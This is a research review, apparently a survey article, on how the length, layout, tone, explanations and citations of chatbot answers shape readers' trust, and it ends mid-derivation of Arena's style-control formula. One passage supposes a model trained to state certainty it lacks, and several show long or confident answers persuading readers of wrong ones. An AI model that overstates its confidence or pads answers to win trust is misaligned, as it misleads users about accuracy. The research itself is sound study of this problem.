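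The clearest figures are for JSON and XML, which are much stricter than headings and bullets. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points with either format, while the larger GPT-4o's fell by 12 points with JSON and 13 with XML. The amount of structure also mattered. GPT-4o mini got 60% of the problems right when it could reason freely and 34% when it had to follow detailed JSON instructions. With a lighter JSON setting, it scored about 9 points below free reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

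In both papers, models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned first and formatted afterwards. In *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o mini recovered 87% of the loss and Haiku, a small Anthropic model, recovered 80%. A chatbot that works out its answer before formatting it can therefore avoid most of the loss, but formatting won't correct an answer that was already wrong.

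## Experiments on how longer explanations change readers' confidence

An explanation that follows an answer may make readers more confident in the answer, even though it can't make the answer more correct. To test this, researchers show people the same answers with longer or shorter explanations and ask how likely each answer is to be right. They can then compare people's confidence with whether the answers are correct.

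### The same answers at three lengths

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest experiment of this kind in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They used multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, all of which are now old models. They picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

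The 179 participants all lived in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The explanations came in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). The researchers gave the model no instruction about length for the long versions and asked for as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

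| Model | Long (median words) | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

No participant saw the same question twice. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in every version, so question difficulty can't explain the differences between versions.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the results are if there is a real difference than if there is none. The Bayes factor was 25 for long against short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations against none. Both are strong evidence of a difference, but they do not measure its size.

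The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a reader is 90% and 60% confident in two correct answers, and 80% and 50% confident in two incorrect ones. The reader is more confident in the correct answer in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations then add five points to every estimate, average confidence rises from 70% to 75%, but the AUC stays at 0.75 because the order of the estimates has not changed.

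Long explanations made people more confident without helping them tell which answers were right. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, which means the results were about four times as likely if there was no real difference than if there was one.

Both AUCs are close to chance, partly because the researchers varied the stated certainty regardless of whether the answer was correct, so readers who took "I am sure" seriously were often misled. Another 122 people saw the models' default explanations, and their AUC was still only about 0.6.

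Going from 9 words to 24 or 34 adds a reason, and it is sensible to have more confidence in an answer that comes with one. The long and short explanations also sometimes differed in content. For example, one question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was their velocity. In its long "not completely sure" explanation, GPT-3.5 raised the possibility that the carts might move in different directions, then concluded that they would move together. In its short "not sure" explanation, it raised a doubt and then gave a different answer. A reader could reasonably trust the long version more. But the extra content did not improve readers' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as it should have if it had generally been good evidence.

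Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read shallowly and used length as a cue, as uninformed readers did in the older persuasion experiments. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the exam questions themselves. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were not significantly better at spotting wrong answers, although these self-ratings may be inaccurate.

The age of the models probably affects how people react to length less than it affects how often that reaction misleads them. If a newer model gets 95% of someone's questions right, that person will usually be right to trust its long answers, but will still have trouble finding the 5% that are wrong.

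### Explanations for correct and incorrect answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people used explanations as well as how confident they felt. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions after seeing answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

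| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.) Without any extra material, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

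Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also raised people's confidence in their own final answers by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right, and by 0.55 when it was wrong. Because the explanations increased agreement more when Theta was right, overall accuracy rose slightly. Explanations would look even better by this measure with a chatbot that is right much more than half the time, since most of the extra agreement would be with correct answers.

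The explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote one, compared with 28% when it gave a wrong answer with an explanation. In ordinary use, a follow-up question is one way someone might discover a mistake.

An explanation can also expose an error. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when its wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, and those questions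 may also have been easier. Still, the result supports the idea that a longer answer gives readers more to check, at least when the check is simple arithmetic. This benefit may not extend to errors that take expertise to notice, since even programmers have missed errors in ChatGPT's answers about code.

Adding an explanation does not always affect confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people in three groups. Two groups saw different kinds of explanation with an AI system's advice, and the third saw no explanation. The groups' average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and the differences were not significant.

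The results may conflict because each person in that study saw only one type of answer. In the other two experiments, the same people saw answers with and without explanations, and those without may have looked worse by comparison. One of Theta's users said, "One sentence answers felt incomplete". People whose chatbot always gives explanations don't have that comparison, so explanations could have a smaller effect in daily use than these experiments suggest.

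### More facts, statistics and citations

Longer answers often contain more evidence, or what looks like evidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people that varied the amount of detail in AI responses. Participants judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely each claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with it. They then read an AI response and rated the claim again.

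The low-detail responses contained one fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while the high-detail responses contained at least two of each. The researchers also varied the tone, using hedges such as "I'm not sure" in some responses, emphatic phrases such as "Undoubtedly" in others, and neither in the rest.

More detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further toward the AI's position and multiplied their odds of changing sides by about 2.4. Compared with hedged responses, neutral ones moved people 5.8 points further and emphatic ones 3.4 points further, but only neutral ones made people significantly more likely to change sides. Readers may find an emphatic chatbot less believable than a neutral one.

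The added detail was relevant evidence, so these results don't show how padding affects readers. Two sources and two statistics are often better grounds for belief than one fact. The AI was also always right about the factual claims, so people who moved toward its position usually improved their beliefs. Participants' accuracy on those claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read the responses. The experiment shows that detail persuades people, but measuring how often it misleads them would require a version with wrong answers.

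The persuasion also cannot have come entirely from careful reading, because participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases. Extra detail did not significantly change this rate.

Other researchers have tested citations separately. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but the increase was smaller when the citations were random. Five citations didn't increase trust more than one did, so the presence of a citation may matter more than the number. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that showing sources increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, while people largely ignored the sources for subjective ones.

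### Headings, lists and bold type

These experiments did not test the effect of layout. ChatGPT's first answers to Kim and colleagues' questions varied from 48 to 213 words, with different numbers of paragraphs and sometimes lists. To make the explanations easier to compare, the researchers told ChatGPT to write a single paragraph of no more than 180 words, which also removed the formatting that makes a typical chatbot answer look organised.

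Very few experiments seem to have varied only headings, lists or bold type and measured whether readers believe the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) states that people trust well-structured and fluent answers more, whether or not they are accurate. But it takes this claim from earlier work, and the claim combines structure with fluency, although an answer can have one without the other.

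Researchers could test how formatting affects confidence by showing people the same correct and incorrect answers with and without Markdown. Formatting would be misleading if it raised confidence in both equally, and helpful if it raised confidence in the correct answers and lowered it in the incorrect ones, perhaps because a list makes a mistake easier to find. For now, the belief that formatting makes readers more likely to accept false answers rests mostly on the evidence about length and on studies of which answers people prefer, not which ones they believe.

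### Conversational tone

A chatbot can also gain trust by sounding friendly or personal, whatever the length or layout of its answers. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested 477 people with a health chatbot that gave false information, and found that a more conversational style increased trust. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) similarly found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

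Tone and length can be hard to separate, because changing one may change the other. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the warmth of a chatbot and how far it tailored its answers to the user. Tailoring made the answers 21 words longer, but length did not predict the change in people's confidence, even among people who had the same version of the chatbot. This is some evidence against a general effect of length, but the study did not vary length deliberately, and 21 words is a small difference. Steyvers and colleagues compared long and short explanations that differed by 40 to 81 words.

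### Making it easier to check

Some remedies, such as adding sources to Theta's answers, try to get readers to check an answer before trusting it. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources increased agreement with its correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and reduced agreement with its incorrect answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's citations.

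However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people who clicked on at least one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Liao and Sundar tested a button that let users check whether evidence supported a chatbot's claims. One group had to press it, a second could choose to, and a third saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with a choice pressed the button, and that trust fell only among people who pressed it.

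Yazan and colleagues found that whether users checked an answer depended mainly on the person, since some always checked and others never did. An optional button will therefore help most those who already tend to be careful. A compulsory one would also reach the others, but it would add a step to every answer.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Another remedy is to tell readers the model's confidence in its answer. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other options. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

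The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers' confidence did. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

| Model | AUC of model's own confidence | AUC of readers, default explanations | AUC of readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

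Readers' confidence also became more realistic. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers are in a group of answers and the percentage of those answers that are correct. When matched wording replaced the default explanations, this error fell from 26 to 15 percentage points for GPT-3.5's answers, from 29 to 23 for PaLM 2's, and from 17 to 11 for GPT-4o mini's.

The researchers got these results by reanalyzing the experiment with nine versions, not by running a new trial. They kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording already matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, these were "not sure" explanations when confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" ones between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones above 75%.

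This method has two weaknesses. First, the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the benefit. That choice doesn't explain the whole benefit, because readers' average AUC across all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65. Second, the participants had seen many explanations in which the stated certainty was wrong. People who use a chatbot with reliable wording might learn to give that wording more attention, or they might stop noticing phrases they see every day.

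In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their discrimination but did not make these choices more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. The wording would be more useful to someone who can look up the doubtful answers or ask an expert.

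Having a model state how sure it is helps readers only if the stated certainty matches the model's actual chance of being right. This remedy is easy to misuse, because a company could train its model to write "I am sure" more often, and readers would then believe wrong answers more.

### Giving arguments for and against

An explanation usually supports the answer it accompanies, so it gives the reader little reason to doubt that answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations that gave reasons both for and against the answer. They gave each participant, a high school graduate, eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was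 right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. The researchers' main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{incorrect answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

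Someone who accepts six answers, two of them incorrect, has a false trust rate of 33%, while someone who accepts all eight, four of them incorrect, has a rate of 50%.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
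| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

False trust was lowest among people who saw arguments for and against, and highest among those who saw no explanation. This contradicts the paper's introduction, where Palod and colleagues write that full reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust. In a footnote, they suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it.

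False trust fell among people who saw the full reasoning because they accepted many more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, while accepting wrong answers about as often. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations did, as measured by the difference between the two acceptance rates. The only distinct advantage of two-sided explanations was that they reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. One-sided explanations increased that number slightly.

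These differences may be due to chance. The paper gives no significance tests for them, and each group made only about 100 judgements of incorrect answers. With so few, two groups would need to differ by roughly 14 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant, and by more if each person's judgements tend to be similar. The reduction from 54.2% to 46.9% is about half that. Two-sided explanations are therefore promising but need a larger trial.

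Showing readers arguments both for and against an answer may also make them doubt correct answers. People who saw both sides accepted 67.7% of the correct answers, compared with 74.0% for those who saw only the arguments in favor. The arguments against an answer can be weak, since the model has to produce some even when the answer is right. In one published example, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the arguments against its answer mostly listed mistakes someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong.

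The two-sided explanations could be twice as long as the one-sided ones, since the researchers allowed up to 250 words for each side, but people who read them accepted fewer answers overall (57% compared with 66%). If a larger trial confirms this, it would mean extra text can lower confidence when it contains reasons for doubt.

Readers may not welcome the change. Participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided explanations helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, compared with 72% for the two-sided ones and 57% for R1's actual reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after seeing only the question and R1's answer, so they could not have described how R1 reached it.

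## Tests in which the errors in the answers are known

To measure how often people choose a wrong answer, researchers can plant errors in some answers or carefully check a chatbot's answers before anyone else judges them.

### Planted errors at two lengths

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, in six ways. One answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor factual errors and one had about three major ones. The other two imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each version in about 100 words and again in about 50, which made 12 kinds of answer. Wu and Aji checked them all by hand and edited any that lacked the intended errors.

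The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while some of the major ones were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji compared every kind of answer with every other kind on all 40 questions, in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 American crowd workers, people paid to do small online jobs. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before each verdict. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. These people had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not necessarily any special knowledge of the topics. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also served as judges.

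Wu and Aji summarised the verdicts using Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every competitor starts at 1000 points, gains points for a win and loses points for a loss. Unexpected results change the ratings more. The table shows five of the 12 kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
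| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| About three major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones. Elo ratings use the same 400-point scale as arenas, so this gap converts to an expected win rate:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-55/400}} \approx 58\%$$

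The crowd modestly preferred the wrong answers. The experts preferred the short correct answers by 137 points, which means that a short correct answer should win about 69% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Both automated judges also ranked short correct answers above long ones with major errors, but not above long ones with several minor errors. GPT-4 favored the long answers with minor errors by 110 points, which implies a win rate of about 65%.

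The crowd workers responded to errors, but more strongly to length. Their score for a 100-word answer fell by 66 points when it contained three major errors, and by 121 points when it was correct but cut to 50 words. The experts' score fell by 270 points for the errors and 133 for the cut.

Each kind of answer appeared in 880 of the crowd's comparisons but only about 33 of the experts', so any single gap between the experts' ratings could be partly due to chance. However, the experts' ratings fall at every step as the factual errors get worse, at both lengths, and this pattern is harder to explain by chance.

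### Reasons to prefer the longer answer

The automated judges had instructions to consider each answer's level of detail along with its helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, which gave them a good reason to prefer 100 words to 50. Wu and Aji expected a preference for length for this reason but still consider it undesirable. GPT-4 sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one even after noticing the errors, so in those cases it gave the errors too little weight.

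Short answers may also be less complete. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored medical answers against lists of criteria, and two models scored higher when told to write more. A longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, so it is reasonable to prefer a correct 100-word answer to a correct 50-word one. Choosing the answer with three major errors is harder to defend, although most of its other advice may be sound, and someone who wants many ideas for coping with stress might still find more good ones in it.

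The crowd workers may not have read carefully. Their ratings all lie between about 920 and 1090, and random clicking would push every rating toward 1000. But random clicking would not favor long answers, so at least some workers must have been responding to length or something that came with it.

The automated judges date from 2023, so they are poor evidence about current ones. However, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that longer medical answers still generally got better evaluations.

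### Rating accuracy separately

A judge who gives a single overall verdict has to weigh detail against factual errors. Wu and Aji tried to avoid this by asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. They also tested whether GPT-4 needed a separate prompt for each verdict or could give all three at once.

| Kind of answer | GPT-4's overall rating | Accuracy, asked alone | Accuracy, asked with the other two |
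|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1146 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1415 | 1120 | 1221 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1206 | 993 | 1054 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 861 | 794 | 805 |

When asked only about accuracy, GPT-4 ranked the short correct answers above every long answer with a factual error. When asked about all three qualities together, it again ranked the long answers with one minor error above the short correct ones. Wu and Aji suspect that the verdicts influence one another, even when the judge is told to keep them independent.

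Rating accuracy separately did not help the crowd workers. They gave short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955. These answers were the same length, so length can't have hidden the difference, and the workers seem not to have noticed or checked the errors. They still rated long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, at about 1030. Asking about accuracy separately can help a judge who notices errors but gives them too little weight, though it can't do much for one who doesn't notice them.

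The experts rated long answers with major errors 1015 for helpfulness and short correct answers 979, the reverse of the order in their overall ratings. The gap is small, and their instructions defined helpfulness partly as depth. Still, a company that asks raters only which answer is more helpful may be collecting opinions about how detailed the answers are.

### Errors in answers about programming

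People may find a model's natural mistakes easier or harder to spot than planted ones. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) studied natural mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The answers came from the free version of the time, which was based on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers labeled them sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answers and sources such as official documentation.

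The study found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary text in 77%. Much of that text repeated the question or an earlier part of the answer, and some gave background the reader did not need. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, only about a quarter more than the human answers, which averaged 214.

Wordiness was not a useful warning of errors here. ChatGPT's answers to popular questions were more often fully correct than its answers to unpopular ones (55% compared with 42%), but they were also more often wordy (84% compared with 72%). Kabir and colleagues think ChatGPT had learned more about popular topics, which would make it more likely to be right and give it more to add. In the tests of very short factual answers, by contrast, wordy responses tended to be less accurate.

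Kabir and colleagues then had 12 programmers, 11 of them students, judge human and ChatGPT answers to some of the questions. These came from a set of eight, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Both answers to each question used the same fonts and code format. Participants could run code and search the web, except Stack Overflow, but they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions each.

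The participants preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's), more concise and more useful. However, they failed to recognise incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time, even though they could test the code.

Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe wrong answers, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". These reasons are plausible, but nobody saw a shorter version of the same wrong answer, so the study can't show how many errors the participants would have missed without the extra text. Participants also guessed correctly which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, and some may have been reacting to the source.

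Kabir and colleagues also report that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. This figure sounds worse than it is, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so someone who ignored correctness would choose a wrong one about 63% of the time. The 77% is also based on only about 20 choices.

### Raters who wanted shorter answers

Not all non-experts favor long answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the answer they preferred in each pair and explain why. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project.

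The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. The experts were twice as likely to treat completeness as decisive. Crowd workers more often cited conciseness or specific details, and often preferred short, direct answers that might be incomplete. Both groups most often based their decision on how easy an answer was to follow.

However, the experts, who paid more attention to facts, chose the longer answer 68% of the time, while the WebGPT workers chose it only 52% to 57% of the time. That could be because the longer answers were more complete, and the experts said they valued completeness.

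The two groups judged different questions, however, and the WebGPT workers could look at source documents, while Wu and Aji's workers could not. Xu and colleagues also did not plant errors, so their results can't show how often either group chose a long wrong answer over a short right one. The results are still good evidence that untrained raters don't always want more text.

### How far expertise protects people

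The meaning of "expert" varies across these studies. Wu and Aji's experts were well-educated readers, while Xu and colleagues' experts knew the subject and took their time. Kabir and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each topic and found no significant link between familiarity and overlooking errors, but 12 participants are too few to rule one out.

People who lack knowledge of a subject are vulnerable to wrong answers about it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 people rate medical answers from doctors and from an AI system, after physicians had labeled the AI answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. This could be due to the AI answers' length, tone or some other feature of the writing.

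Knowledge only partly protects people from wrong AI answers. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Each suggestion was only a category, without a persuasive explanation, so experts can follow a wrong answer even when it doesn't look thorough.

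Experts also do not always put accuracy first. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who compared models' answers to questions the clinicians had asked. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. If both answers were usually correct, accuracy would seldom have decided the vote. Bold type and lists were significantly related to the clinicians' choices, but length was not once the researchers controlled for other features.

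In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a 2026 test of current models, experts rated the models' answers to 30 patient questions about brain diseases that affect vision. Longer or more structured answers did not necessarily get higher ratings.

### Experts and answers of similar length

A better test would keep the length of the answers the same, which takes more than a word limit. For *CQA-Eval* (2025), researchers told two models to write no more than 270 words, the length of the longest answer by a physician in their dataset. Both models still wrote longer answers than the physicians on average, because most of the physicians' answers were well below the limit.

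*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared a small model trained for counseling with GPT-4o, both with and without a length constraint. Counseling experts preferred the trained model in both cases, so its length does not explain their preference. They rated it less clear than GPT-4o only when length was unconstrained.

Some researchers adjust for length afterwards instead. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior British diabetes clinicians answer questions about patients' glucose readings. The clinicians then rated one another's answers and those of a system based on GPT-5.1, without being told which was which. The system scored 4.37 out of 5 on average and the clinicians 3.58. The system's answers were longer, but adjusting for word count did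 not account for the gap. Raters flagged major safety concerns in 0.7% of ratings for both. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, however, blinded physicians rated human answers as slightly clearer and more reliable than the AI's, and found the length of both about equally appropriate.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality by varying its instructions about depth, precision and completeness. In the main experiment, practicing lawyers chose the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Because the better outputs also tended to be longer, the researchers regenerated the worse output in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better output, beyond the 50% expected by chance, was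 associated with length. If that share applied to all the pairs, lawyers would choose the better output only about 56% of the time at equal length.

That estimate assumes that being longer helps a better output as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues also warn that the effect may not be a bias, because good legal work often has to cover more exceptions. "Better" here means that Claude was told to do better work, since the researchers did not plant specific errors.

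The lawyers also scored outputs against detailed checklists, but these scores put the better output ahead only 54.2% of the time, less often than direct comparisons did. The checklists may have left out qualities that lawyers recognise but find hard to list. Alternatively, the direct comparisons may have done better partly because lawyers favoured longer outputs, which happened to be better in this experiment.

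In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested longer AI outputs that were similar in length and contained known errors. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

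| GPT-4's output | Average words | Followed when wrong | Followed when right | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 | 25–31% | 81–90% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 209 | 63–80% | 75–88% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 30% | 91–94% | +12.2 points |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. For the list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on it. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.)

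The list and the step-by-step reasoning were about the same length, but radiologists were more than twice as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it came at the top of a list. The reasoning was three times as long as the bare diagnosis, yet radiologists weren't much more likely to accept an error when they saw it. Length therefore can't explain the pattern. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gave radiologists something to check, whereas five named options looked like a complete set and discouraged them from thinking of others. If so, the list misled them by looking thorough, though it differed from the reasoning in content as well as layout.

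GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, which weakens the comparison. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 lists, while its step-by-step reasoning reached a wrong diagnosis in four cases. The errors in the lists may have been more tempting. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists were correct 95.8% of the time with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. But this check removed many of the cases in which the AI's output could have made the most difference.

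## What votes on public comparison sites show

Arenas are sites where visitors compare two models' answers. They collect far more judgements than the experiments described so far, and the voters ask their own questions. But nobody plants errors in the answers or checks which one is correct, so researchers must use statistics to separate the influence of length and layout from everything else voters might care about.

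### How Arena collects votes

The best-known site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company. Visitors enter a prompt and vote on two anonymous answers, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Compar:IA, the French government's arena, collects votes in much the same way. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the rankings only if the models were still anonymous when the visitor voted.

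Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter for very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and one for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. Another filter removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters deal with repetition, cheating and random clicking, but a sincere vote for a wrong answer still counts.

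### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction called style control, adapted from an earlier length correction for automated judges. Style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length in tokens and its number of headings, lists and bold passages.

The first step is to measure how much two answers differ. For length, the difference is:

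$$d = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the total makes this a relative difference. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, even though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The same formula applies to headings, lists and bold type, where it can give odd results. Compared with an answer that has no bold phrases, an answer with one and an answer with fifty both get a difference of 1.

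LMSYS then normalises each difference. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who reuse the method in *RSI Arena*, specify that this means standardising the differences across all the votes. One unit is therefore one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary. Zilinskas and colleagues describe Arena's scaling in the same way.

The last step is to add the four standardised differences, *z*, to the formula for the chance that A wins:

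$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

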